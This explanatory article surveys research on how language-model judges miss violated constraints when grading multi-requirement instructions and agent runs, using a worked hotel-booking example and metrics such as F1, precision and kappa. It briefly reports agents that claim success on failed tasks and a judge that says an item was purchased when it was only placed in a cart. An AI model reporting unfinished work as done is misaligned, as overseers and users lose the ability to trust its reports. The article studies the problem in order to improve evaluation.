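# Why language-model judges miss violated constraints in multi-requirement instructions

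## What a judge has to do when an instruction sets several requirements

A language-model judge is a language model that decides whether a piece of work meets an instruction. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and a hand-written rule accepts only the answers its author foresaw. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared the rules that several web benchmarks ship with against expert labels, and the rules accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts counted as successful. One rule rejected a correct reply about Acadia National Park because the reply was a full sentence instead of the name alone.

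Judges have two main uses when instructions set several requirements. They score text that another model has written, such as a summary, an itinerary or an email. They also decide whether an agent finished its task. An agent is a language model that operates a browser or a computer by itself until it ends the run.

A constraint is one requirement in an instruction that a response can meet or break separately from the others. A checklist is the list of those constraints, and the judge has to check each one. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a test set for judges, gives a small example. The instruction asks for two grammatical sentences that never use the letter "e", and the response ends with "A fox hops near a lone tree." The checklist has three entries: exactly two sentences, no "e", and correct grammar. The response has two sentences and correct grammar, but it uses "e" in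 "near", "lone" and "tree".

When judging a text response, a judge can find most of what it needs in the text it is given. An agent's work is harder to present to a judge. The trajectory records the agent's actions, its stated reasoning, and the pages or screenshots it saw. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory as alternating screenshots and actions, from a handful of steps for filling in a form to hundreds for longer jobs. The final state is what the page, cart, booking or file shows when the agent stops. The verdict is the judge's overall answer, success or failure.

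A judge has to check the final state rather than rely on the agent's own report of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined runs on AppWorld, a suite of personal-app tasks where success is determined by the contents of a database. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of the failures came with a claim of success. Judges can make the same false claim. Lù and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found the right cereal, put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

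### A booking that looks right

Suppose a user gives a web agent this instruction:

> Book the cheapest double room in Lisbon for two adults, arriving Friday 12 March 2027 for three nights, with free cancellation up to 5 days before arrival, a guest rating of at least 8.5, and a total under €450 including taxes.

The agent searches, applies some filters, and books a room listed at €418 plus €44 tax, with free cancellation until 6 March. The confirmation page is the final state.

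| Constraint | Final state | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| One double room, booked | Confirmed booking of one double room | Yes |
| In Lisbon | Lisbon | Yes |
| For two adults | Two adults | Yes |
| Arrival Friday 12 March 2027 | 12 March 2027 | Yes |
| Three nights | Departure 15 March | Yes |
| Free cancellation up to 5 days before arrival | Free until 6 March | No |
| Guest rating at least 8.5 | Above 8.5 | Yes |
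| Total under €450 including taxes | €418 + €44 = €462 | No |
| The cheapest that qualifies | Prices of other rooms not shown | Open |

Most of the booking is correct, and its two faults are easy to miss because the details around them look correct. The listed price of €418 is under the limit, but the total is €12 over it. The booking offers free cancellation, but its deadline of six days before arrival is stricter than one of five days, even though it may sound more generous. A user who cancels on 7 March, five days before arrival on 12 March, has to pay. A confirmation page for one hotel cannot show whether another room met every condition at a lower price.

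*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebJudge, a judge built to score web agents on 300 live-website tasks. Each bad booking that such a judge accepts raises an agent's benchmark score. Training pipelines also turn verdicts into rewards. In *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a run on a live website earns a positive reward only if its format is valid and a judge marks it successful.

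The booking is a near miss, meaning work that meets every constraint but one or breaks one by a small margin. How strictly to treat small margins is partly a choice. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and assume that most users forgive rounding $5.95 to $6. Under the stricter WebJudge prompt, a run fails if the user asks for a price range of $25 to $200 and the agent filters for $0 to $200. The Lisbon user gave a ceiling and said that taxes count towards it, so €462 is hard to excuse as rounding. But the choice of standard can change results considerably. Rosset and colleagues re-read 30 runs that the AGENTREWARDBENCH annotators had labelled successful and, under their own guidelines, counted 8 as failures.

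### One overall verdict or one check per constraint

A judge can evaluate the work in two ways. In overall judging, it reads the instruction and the work and returns a single verdict. In per-constraint judging, it returns an answer for each constraint on the checklist, and a rule combines those answers into a verdict.

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, define the per-constraint task formally. Given an instruction, a checklist of *n* constraints and a response, the judge assigns each constraint *k* a value *j*ₖ, which is 1 if the response follows it and 0 if not. The response's score is the average:

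*r* = (*j*₁ + *j*₂ + … + *j*ₙ) / *n*

Leaving "the cheapest" aside, the Lisbon booking meets six of eight constraints and scores 0.75. That score is useful for ranking it against other attempts, but the booking still failed because the user asked for all eight.

An overall judge has to find the constraints in the instruction, look for evidence on each, check that evidence against the constraint, and weigh the results before it outputs anything. If it never added the tax to the room price, its answer of "success" doesn't reveal the omission. A per-constraint judge has to give a separate verdict on the price. That verdict may still be wrong, but a developer can see it and test for the error.

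Wen and colleagues tested judges with and without per-constraint checks on 842 instructions with 6,011 responses. They measured how well each judge's ranking of the responses correlated with human preferences, where 1 is a perfect match and around 0 is no match. Per-constraint checks improved the correlation for every general-purpose model they ran both ways. It rose from 0.513 to 0.572 for Gemini-3-Flash, from 0.456 to 0.519 for GPT-5-mini, and from 0.054 to 0.238 for the weaker Llama-3.3-70B.

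The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of judging each constraint separately. The per-constraint judges received checklists that people had already corrected, while the overall judges had to work out the constraints themselves, so part of the gain comes from having a good list. The overall judges also compared responses in pairs rather than giving each a yes or no. The main weakness remained even with a checklist. The best per-constraint judge, Gemini-3-Pro, had an F1 score (explained below) of 0.909 for recognising constraints that a response met, but only 0.681 for those it broke. Human annotators scored 0.923 and 0.744.

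Many working systems fall between the two formats. WebJudge lists the "key points" of a task, picks out the relevant screenshots, and then returns one success or failure for the whole run. Its prompt includes an instruction to check every key point, but the output has no separate field for each. The Universal Verifier of Rosset and colleagues comes closer to separate checks. It writes a set of scoring criteria from the task alone, before it receives the trajectory, awards points on each, and then makes a separate yes-or-no decision on whether the user's goal was achieved. For text, the judge in *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, decides on each active constraint individually. Lee and colleagues put the whole checklist into one prompt and ask for one label per entry, so per-constraint judging does not require a separate model call for each constraint.

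Even when a judge checks a single requirement, it needs a rule for work that only partly meets it. Lee and colleagues allow three labels, "yes", "partial" and "no", and found that judges marked partly met constraints as "yes" more often than as "partial". The guideline for human annotators in *IF-CRITIC* (2025) has no middle label, so any omission or error means "Not Followed". The strict rule suits the Lisbon case, because a cancellation window that closes a day early is of no use to someone who needs that day.

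### Measuring a judge's errors

The miss rate is the share of violated constraints that the judge marks as met. Suppose a judge catches the €462 total but marks the cancellation date as met. It has missed one of two violations, so its miss rate is 50%, even though it labelled seven of the eight settled constraints correctly.

Accuracy can hide a high miss rate because most constraints in most responses are met. Of the 653 constraints in the test set of Lee and colleagues, 555 are labeled "yes", 33 "partial" and 65 "no". A program that always answered "yes" would be right on 85.0% of them and miss every violation. Eight of the eleven judge configurations that Lee and colleagues tested were less accurate than this program. That does not make them worse judges than the program, since some of their errors came from being too strict or from confusing "partial" with "no", but accuracy alone cannot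 distinguish them from a program that checks nothing.

A judge makes a false acceptance when it accepts work that broke at least one constraint, and a false rejection when it rejects work that met them all. Missing a violation does not always lead to a false acceptance. The judge that overlooked the cancellation date but caught the price can still correctly reject the booking.

Real counts make the remaining measures easier to follow. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes a judge for desktop and browser tasks and compares its verdicts on 100 runs with those of human reviewers. The reviewers found 29 successes and 71 failures. The judge accepted 23 of the successes and rejected the other 6, along with all 71 failures. The right-hand column below shows an invented judge that also makes 6 errors, but by accepting failures.

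| Measure | *Interactive Reward Agent* | Invented lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 23 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Failures accepted | 0 of 71 | 6 of 71 |
| Agreement with reviewers | 94% | 94% |
| False acceptance rate | 0% | 8.5% |
| False rejection rate | 20.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 23/23 = 100% | 29/35 = 82.9% |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Precision is the share of success verdicts that are correct. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, here 23 of 29, or 79.3%. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either is low. Wen and colleagues also compute F1 for the opposite class, to score the detection of broken constraints separately.

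Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected from two raters who label at random but keep their own overall proportions, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The reviewers called 29% of the runs successes and the judge 23%. By chance they would agree on success in 0.29 × 0.23 = 6.7% of runs and on failure in 0.71 × 0.77 = 54.7%, so *p*ₑ is about 0.613. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or 0.84. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

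F1 and kappa both rank the lenient judge higher, although it accepted six failed runs and the real judge accepted none. Neither measure accounts for which kind of error does more harm. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that false acceptances are much more harmful in agent evaluation, because a false acceptance certifies a broken agent without anyone noticing, while a false rejection leads to a retry or a discarded sample. If that is right, precision and the false acceptance rate are the measures to check first.

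A judge's false acceptance rate is the share of failed runs it accepts, while its precision is the share of accepted runs that succeeded. Precision falls when successes are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes. If 50 of 100 runs succeed, it accepts 45 good runs and 5 bad ones, so its precision is 90%. If only 10 succeed, it accepts 9 good runs and 9 bad ones, and its precision drops to 50% even though the judge hasn't changed. Lù and colleagues reported that none of their 12 judges exceeded 70% precision, so at least three in ten of each judge's success verdicts were wrong. That doesn't mean the judges accepted three in ten failures. Xue and colleagues later reported 82.0% precision on the same collection of runs, with WebJudge using o4-mini.

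Real judges with nearly the same F1 can also differ widely in how many failed runs they accept. Rosset and colleagues tested three judges on 140 web runs. The judge from WebVoyager, an older web benchmark, had an F1 of 0.73 and WebJudge had 0.74, but they wrongly accepted 45% and 22% of the failed runs respectively. The Universal Verifier had an F1 of 0.81 and wrongly accepted 1% of the failed runs, but it rejected 32% of the successful ones. Its developers had compared successive designs on the same 140 runs, so its false acceptance rate of 8% on a second set of 106, labelled by outside annotators, is probably the better guide. Giving the WebVoyager judge a stronger model, GPT-5.2, cut its false acceptance rate on the 140 runs from 45% to 10% but raised its false rejection rate from 24% to 44%, so much of the apparent improvement in detection came from rejecting more runs overall.

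## What happens to judging accuracy as constraints are added

Judges rank competing responses less reliably when instructions have more constraints. Some judges also make more mistakes when they check a whole checklist in one call than when they check one constraint at a time. But their answers don't become less stable as the list grows, and it is still unclear whether adding a ninth constraint makes a judge more likely to miss a violation of the first.

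### Ranking responses gets harder

IF-RewardBench, the test set of Wen and colleagues, provides the most direct support for the claim. Its instructions average 5.38 constraints each, and 16 language models wrote the responses. Two people labelled each response constraint by constraint, and a third settled their disagreements, unless the source benchmark came with a script that could do the labelling. The responses met 74.6% of the constraints.

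Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges. Fourteen were general-purpose language models, and eight were reward models, which developers train specifically to score responses. They tested ranking only on pairs in which one response met every constraint the other met and at least one more, so the right order doesn't depend on which constraints matter most. The ranking correlation is Kendall's, so a judge that reverses every pair scores −1. No reward model scored above 0.2. The table gives results for some of the general-purpose models, each using a checklist.

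| Judge | F1, met constraints | F1, violated constraints | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |

The judges' scores differ little on met constraints but widely on violated ones. The high scores in the first column partly reflect how common met constraints are. If 74.6% of constraints are met, a program that marks every constraint as met gets an F1 of about 0.85 on that class (2 × 0.746 / 1.746), roughly what Qwen-3-32B scored. The comparison is approximate because Wen and colleagues computed F1 separately for each example.

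F1 on violated constraints combines missed violations with false alarms. A judge could score 0.68 by catching 60% of violations when 79% of the violations it flags are real, or by catching 79% when 60% of those it flags are real. The scores therefore show that judges are poor at separating violations from the rest, but not how many violations they miss.

The ranking correlation fell as the number of constraints per instruction rose. It was also lower in conversations of four turns or more, and when stronger models had written the responses. Wen and colleagues attribute the drop with stronger models to their responses being better and more alike, which gives the judge smaller differences to detect.

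The pattern did not hold for two-turn conversations with few constraints, where judges did unexpectedly badly. Wen and colleagues traced the dip to IHEval, a benchmark that supplied about 20% of the instructions with a system prompt (standing orders that a developer gives the model before the user writes anything). IHEval's system prompts often conflict with what the user asks, and its instructions have at most three constraints. When judges compared whole responses in pairs, they tended to prefer the one that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. On these instructions, GLM-4.6 had a ranking correlation of −0.568, far worse than random ordering, and even Gemini-3-Flash reached only 0.161. The instructions were hard because of the conflict, not because they had few constraints. Instructions with many constraints may also have some other feature that makes them hard.

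Judging accuracy also depends on how constraints relate to each other. Wen and colleagues separate simple lists of requirements from chains, where one step builds on another, and selections, where a condition decides what the response should do (for example, "If the customer is angry, apologise; otherwise, thank them"). Judges labelled constraints in chains and selections less accurately than those in simple lists. In the customer example, a judge has to work out whether the customer is angry before it can check for an apology, and if it gets that wrong, it will check for the wrong response.

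Part of the fall in ranking accuracy would happen even if judges checked each constraint as accurately in long lists as in short ones. Suppose a judge mislabels each constraint 10% of the time, independently, and compares two responses that differ on exactly one constraint. With two constraints, it scores the better response higher in about 75% of cases and lower in about 3%, with ties in the rest. With eight, those figures are about 62% and 13%, because the judge can make errors on seven other constraints instead of one, and those errors can cancel or reverse the real difference. Wen and colleagues plot ranking accuracy, not label accuracy, against the number of constraints, so we can't tell from their result how much of the fall comes from worse checking.

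### Label accuracy and the program that always says "yes"

MCJudgeBench, the test set of Lee and colleagues, measures labels directly, with one response for each of its 141 instructions. The main score is what Lee and colleagues call the Constraint-level Judge Accuracy Ratio:

accuracy ratio = constraints where the judge's label matches the human label / all constraints

The ratio pools all the constraints, so an instruction with ten of them counts five times as much as one with two. Lee and colleagues also report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "yes", "partial" and "no", so the 33 "partial" constraints count as much in total as the 555 labelled "yes".

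The program that answers "yes" to everything has an accuracy ratio of 555/653, or 0.850, but its macro-F1 is only 0.306 because its F1 is 0.919 on "yes" and zero on the other two labels. Both figures follow from the label counts, and the table compares them with some of the eleven runs that Lee and colleagues report.

| Judge | Accuracy ratio | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 |
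| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without reasoning | 0.855 | 0.518 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 0.853 | 0.529 |
| *Always "yes" (arithmetic)* | *0.850* | *0.306* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.809 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.770 | 0.441 |

Three of the eleven runs are more accurate than the program, but two of those three have the second- and third-lowest macro-F1 of all the runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning has the best macro-F1 but is less accurate than the program. A developer who picked a judge by accuracy alone could easily choose the small Qwen model over Sonnet. Lee and colleagues point out that the Qwen model may also have had an advantage because a model from the same family wrote the responses.

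All the judges whose results Lee and colleagues broke down by label were most accurate on constraints labelled "yes", less accurate on "no" and least accurate on "partial", which most judges tended to mark "yes". For example, a user might ask for the prices of all five hotels in an itinerary and get only four. A judge that sees the four prices and answers "yes" has found evidence for the constraint but hasn't checked that it covers every hotel. The test set has only 33 "partial" constraints, so the exact scores on them are uncertain, but most models erred in the same direction.

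### Stability does not fall with the number of constraints

Lee and colleagues report stability, but not accuracy, by number of constraints. They had each judge label the same response five times with random sampling on, then measured the share of constraints on which the five labels were not all the same. This share ranged from 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 35.4% for Llama 3.2 3B.

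This share did not rise with the length of the checklist, as it would if more constraints made judging harder in every respect. Most judges were least stable on instructions with two constraints and became steadier as the list grew, while Haiku without reasoning was steady at every length. Lee and colleagues suggest that a longer list splits the task into clearer parts, while a list of two may contain broad requirements for which the boundary between "yes" and "partial" is vague. This explanation is a guess, and the test set of 141 instructions has few at each length.

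Stability is a poor substitute for accuracy, since a program that always answers "yes" is perfectly stable. With reasoning switched on, Haiku's macro-F1 rose from 0.585 to 0.603, but the share of constraints it labeled inconsistently also rose, from 2.9% to 14.1%. Lee and colleagues also turned random sampling off and changed only the presentation of the task, for example by reversing the order of the constraints. Between 2.9% and 10.5% of labels changed, depending on the judge. When a change affected whether a label was correct, it turned wrong labels into right ones nearly as often as the reverse. Unstable labels therefore mark the constraints on which a judge is uncertain, and a longer checklist doesn't seem to contain a larger share of those.

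### One constraint at a time or the whole checklist

A long checklist also gives a judge more to do in a single call. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this by giving judges the same constraints either one per call or as a full checklist in one call. Its test set has 3,486 items, each consisting of an instruction, a response and one constraint that the response either meets or breaks. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met constraints and on broken ones, so a judge that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

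When the judge wrote out its reasons first, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% on a sample of the items with one constraint per call and 70.4% with the whole checklist. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9%. The gaps were about as large without written reasons. The pattern is less uniform when the results are split by the benchmark's two difficulty levels.

| Judge and subset | One per call | Whole checklist | Difference |
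|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Easy | 95.7% | 79.8% | 16.0 points |
| GPT-4.1, Hard | 63.2% | 59.0% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Easy | 88.0% | 77.2% | 10.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Hard | 62.8% | 57.6% | 5.2 points |

The way Pan and colleagues built the test set probably inflates these gaps. They started with 20,685 constraints, had four models check every checklist in a single call, and kept only the constraints on which the models disagreed. Whole-checklist judging had therefore already proved unreliable on every item that remained. The four models then checked each of these constraints individually. Where they now agreed, their shared answer became the correct label and the item went into the Easy set. GPT-4.1 was one of the four, so its 95.7% on Easy items partly measures agreement with its own earlier answers.

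Qwen2.5-32B was not among those four models but still lost 10.8 points on Easy items, so the selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect. On Hard items the advantage is smaller and sometimes reverses. For Hard instructions that involve a system prompt, both judges did better with the whole checklist, GPT-4.1 by 67.4% to 63.2%.

The Hard scores also need care because some of the models tested helped build the Hard set. GPT-4o fell from 84.4% on Easy items to 56.0% on Hard ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% on Hard, both close to guessing. Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four models whose disagreements defined the Hard set, and o3, the top scorer at 84.8%, was one of the two that supplied its labels. When two people checked 160 items from across the benchmark, they agreed with 85.0% of the labels, so some of the judges' apparent errors are probably labeling errors.

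Other comparisons suggest that long checklists affect some judges more than others. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that checking several criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Checking them together also made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more likely to answer "true", which can cause it to miss violations. The size of this shift varied with the criterion's position in the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

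Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had much newer judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) assess criteria both one at a time and as a whole set. They were testing whether cheap classifiers could replace such judges, using 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven benchmarks with human judgments. Their conclusions held with both methods. This is only indirect evidence that the judges did equally well both ways, since a small loss in accuracy could leave the conclusions intact. Also, most of the data are quality ratings on a scale, such as essay scores, not constraints that a response meets or breaks.

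Wen and colleagues put the whole checklist into one call, citing earlier work in which reasoning models performed better and cost less that way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, states that adding dimensions to a checklist creates more ways for them to interfere with each other. The measurements fit that description for small and older judges, but recent judges may lose only a little accuracy.

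### Obvious violations are easy to catch

The judges in *SEQUOR* caught nearly every violation, which seems to contradict the findings above. Before using judges in its benchmark, *SEQUOR* tested them on 500 constraints paired with 500 tasks. It asked Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 to write one answer that met the constraint and another that deliberately broke it. Four judges then checked each answer against its single constraint.

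| Judge | Met, judge correct | Broken, judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 87.9% | 98.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% |

The judges marked between 0.7% and 1.7% of the broken constraints as met. They more often made the mistake of rejecting good answers, the opposite of what Pan, Wen and Lee's test sets would suggest.

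The test's design made violations easy to detect. A model told to break "answer entirely in capital letters" will write in lower case, while a model trying to comply might slip on one word. The developers also dropped any constraint on which GPT-oss-120B, Qwen3-235B Instruct and GLM-4.7 disagreed too often, and these three models were later among the four judges tested. The developers checked only some of the answers by hand, so some of the "good" answers that judges rejected may have broken their constraint.

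SEQUOR's results show that these judges understand the constraints and can recognise a clear breach. They provide little evidence about whether the judges would catch a near miss, such as a €462 booking under a €450 limit, and none about accuracy on longer lists, because every check involved one constraint.

### Which kinds of constraint are hard

Studies that vary the number of constraints often vary their type too, which also affects how well judges do. Wen and colleagues compared judges on seven types of constraint using the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score from −1 to 1 that accounts for true and false positives and negatives and gives no credit for always choosing the more common label. Judges did better on numerical and format constraints than on style and situation constraints (situation includes things like the social setting of a reply). They also fell furthest behind people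 on style and situation.

This goes against the common claim that judges are especially weak on numbers. Pan and colleagues also found no consistent weakness on numbers. The table shows how often four judges were right on the paper's test set.

| Judge | All constraints | Quantity limits | Order of items | Role or persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.5% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 71.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.2% | 86.6% | 94.7% | 81.6% |
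| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 68.7% | 61.3% | 72.0% |
| o3-mini | 81.4% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Quantity limits were easier than average for o3-mini to judge, slightly harder for GPT-4o, and about average for the other two. GPT-4o's main weakness was order, such as whether a list runs from oldest to newest. Three of the four judges did worse than their average at judging whether a response kept to a role.

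The two studies disagree about format constraints. Wen and colleagues found them relatively easy to judge, while Pan and colleagues list them among the common failures. The way Pan and colleagues selected items may explain the difference. They left out constraints on which four models immediately agreed, such as whether a response is a table, so the format constraints that remained were harder to judge.

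All of these results concern text that the judge can see. It can check "at least three clues in each explanation" by counting items in that text. To check the Lisbon price limit, it has to find two amounts in different places, realise that both belong to the total, add them and compare the sum with €450. A judge that does well on word and item counts may not do as well on this kind of check.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

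Much of the disagreement comes from mixing different measures. Wen and colleagues show that ranking gets worse as constraints are added, while Lee and colleagues show that stability does not. The common claim is about accuracy on individual constraints, but neither study plots that accuracy against the number of constraints.

Differences in how often constraints are violated further complicate comparisons, because F1 on violated constraints falls as violations become rarer. In SEQUOR, GPT-oss-120B caught 98.8% of violations and wrongly rejected 11.5% of met constraints. A judge with those rates would have an F1 on violations of 0.94 if half of all constraints were violated, 0.85 if a quarter were, as in IF-RewardBench, and 0.65 if a tenth were. The score falls because met constraints make up a larger share of those the judge rejects.

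Cohen's kappa is also affected by how rare violations are, and that rarity can make raw agreement look excellent. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) compared a judge with small programs that check numeric limits, such as caps on budgets and durations. The judge and the programs agreed in 99.4% of cases on whether a proposal violated a limit, yet kappa was only 0.37. Those two figures imply that chance agreement would have been about 99.0%, because hardly any limits were broken.

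The number of constraints is also tangled up with other properties of the instructions. The three parts of MCJudgeBench show how.

| Part | Constraints per instruction | Words per instruction | Labelled "no" or "partial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.73 | 39 | 8.4% |
| Hard | 6.46 | 60 | 12.8% |
| Complex | 4.54 | 228 | 23.7% |

The Complex instructions have fewer constraints than the Hard ones, but they are nearly four times as long, and responses to them violate almost twice as large a share of constraints. They also come from a different benchmark. A chart of judge accuracy against number of constraints would mix the effect of adding constraints with the effects of these other differences. An instruction with four constraints might look harder to judge than one with six because it is longer, it covers a different topic, or its response contains more violations to miss.

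Some types of constraint are broken far more often than others. In *Models Recall What They Violate*, proposals fell short on 2.5% of checks for prohibitions and 19.8% of checks for resource limits, although only seven constraints were resource limits. If longer instructions contain more budgets and deadlines, responses to them will contain more violations too.

### A test that isolates the number of constraints

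To test whether extra constraints cause a judge to miss violations, an experimenter would have to keep the violation fixed and change only the other constraints. In the Lisbon booking, for example, the cancellation deadline falls a day too early. The judge would first receive only the deadline constraint and the confirmation page, then the same page with one more constraint on the checklist, then three more, then seven.

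The cancellation constraint should keep the same wording and relative position in the list, and the work should meet all the added constraints so that no other fault affects the judge's verdict. Neutral text can make up the difference in length. Each booking also needs a matching version whose deadline really is five days before arrival. Without it, a judge that becomes more lenient with long lists would look the same as one that can no longer tell the two deadlines apart. This design would give a miss rate and a false alarm rate for the same constraint at each list length.

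"More constraints" can mean that the user's instruction contains more requirements, that the judge's checklist has more entries, or that the judge has to return more labels in one call. A good experiment would vary these three separately. A developer can reduce the number of labels per call by splitting up the checklist, but can't remove the user's requirements.

None of the four main test sets does all this. Pan and colleagues come close by judging the same items alone and as part of a checklist, but they have only two conditions, and checklist length varies between items. FollowBench adds constraints step by step to one base instruction, but it tests the models that write responses, not the judges.

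*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) has a more suitable design. It groups instructions by number of constraints, with 100 instructions each at two, three and four constraints and 60 at five, and it creates violations by altering the instructions. The two-constraint instructions set a topic and a total word count, the three-constraint instructions add a tone, and the four-constraint instructions add required keywords. Because the same constraints recur, an experimenter could track a judge's accuracy on the word count from two constraints to four, but not to five, because the five-constraint instructions drop the word count.

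*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) comes closest to the experiment. It keeps the response fixed and changes the set of criteria that the judge evaluates together. The verdict on a single criterion changes with the others in the set, which is good evidence that judges don't treat criteria as independent. This doesn't settle whether longer lists produce more misses, because some of the changes may correct a wrong verdict.

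## Turning the instruction into a list of constraints

A judge that works from a checklist checks only what is on it. If the checklist includes "free cancellation" but omits the five-day deadline, the judge can find the right page, read it correctly and still accept the wrong room.

The table shows a plausible but careless checklist for the Lisbon instruction.

| Checklist entry | What the user asked for | Answer for the booking |
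|---|---|---|
| Double room in Lisbon | One double room in Lisbon, booked | Yes |
| Two adults | Two adults | Yes |
| 12 March, three nights | Arrival on Friday 12 March 2027; a stay of three nights | Yes |
| Free cancellation | Free cancellation up to 5 days before arrival | Yes |
| Guest rating at least 8.5 | Guest rating at least 8.5 | Yes |
| Price under €450 | Total under €450 including taxes | Yes |
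| Cheapest | Cheapest room that meets all the other constraints | Open |

If we again leave out "cheapest", the booking now meets all six entries and scores 1.0, up from 0.75 on the full checklist. Each answer is correct for the entry as written, because the room comes with free cancellation and its listed price is €418. A developer who compared the judge's answers with human answers to the same entries would find no errors.

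The third entry also merges two constraints. If the agent had booked the right date for only two nights, the judge would have to give one label to an entry that is half right. A checklist can also split too much, for example if it has one entry for "total under €450" and another for "taxes included". A judge could answer yes to the first because the price is €418 and yes to the second because the page lists a tax, and no entry would require it to add the tax to the price. The definition of a constraint settles most such cases. The number of nights can be wrong while the date is right, so it needs its own entry. "Including taxes" only specifies how to measure the total, so it belongs in the same entry as the limit.

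### How benchmarks build their checklists

Researchers who test instruction following need lists of constraints for hundreds of instructions. One way to get them is to build each instruction from known constraints. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a simple request and adds one constraint per level, up to five. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, and then for five Chinese films released before 1990. The benchmark has 820 instructions. Programs check the answers where fixed rules suffice, and a GPT-4 model judges the open-ended ones.

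The FollowBench prompt shows the judge the original request, the version at each level, and the response to the last version. The judge has to work out for itself which constraint each level added, decide whether the response meets it, and finish with one "YES" or "NO" per level. Because the prompt fixes the number of labels, the judge can't silently skip a constraint, though it can still misstate one. Jiang and colleagues report that an ablation study (a test with one feature removed) supports showing the judge how the instruction grew. The method doesn't work for the Lisbon booking. A user writes that whole instruction at once, so there are no earlier versions to compare.

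FollowBench reports two satisfaction rates. For *m* instructions with *n* constraints each, let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if response *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 if not. Then

hard satisfaction rate = (1/*m*) Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ₁ × *s*ᵢ₂ × … × *s*ᵢₙ)

soft satisfaction rate = (1/*mn*) Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ₁ + *s*ᵢ₂ + … + *s*ᵢₙ)

If one response meets all three of its constraints and another meets two of three, the hard rate is 1/2 and the soft rate is 5/6. A judge that misses the one violation raises both to 1.

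*InFoBench* (2024) splits finished instructions into yes/no questions. *TOWER* (2024), which reuses the data, counts 2,250 questions for 500 instructions and has GPT-4-Turbo answer them. InFoBench's score, the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, is the share of questions answered yes. A question can cover a whole condition, as in "Is the total, including taxes, under €450?", but only if its writer includes every part.

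When a model writes the questions, people need to check them. *XIFBench* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, uses GPT-4o to extract the questions and had two annotators review the questions for a tenth of the instructions. One criterion was that the instruction must explicitly state the requirement. This check exposes invented questions but misses dropped constraints, because they have no question to review. To find those, a reviewer has to start from the instruction and look for each phrase in the checklist.

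*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) presents ComplexBench, which also records how constraints depend on each other. (Bosi Wen is the first author of ComplexBench, IF-RewardBench and IF-CRITIC, so the three are not independent.) Its annotators mark simple lists ("And"), chains and selections, and write a yes/no question for each constraint and each of these structures. In one example, the user wants a description of a painting, in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The painting is the *Mona Lisa*, so the description should be in Chinese. A plain average of the answers would still give an English description credit for the constraints it met within the English branch. ComplexBench instead combines the answers according to their dependencies.

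A flat list is enough for most everyday requests. In ComplexBench, Wen and colleagues counted the structures in 300 general and 300 professional instructions from a chat service, and found conditions and nested structures mainly in the professional ones. The Lisbon instruction is almost a flat list, but "cheapest" depends on every other entry, because it means the cheapest of the rooms that meet the other constraints.

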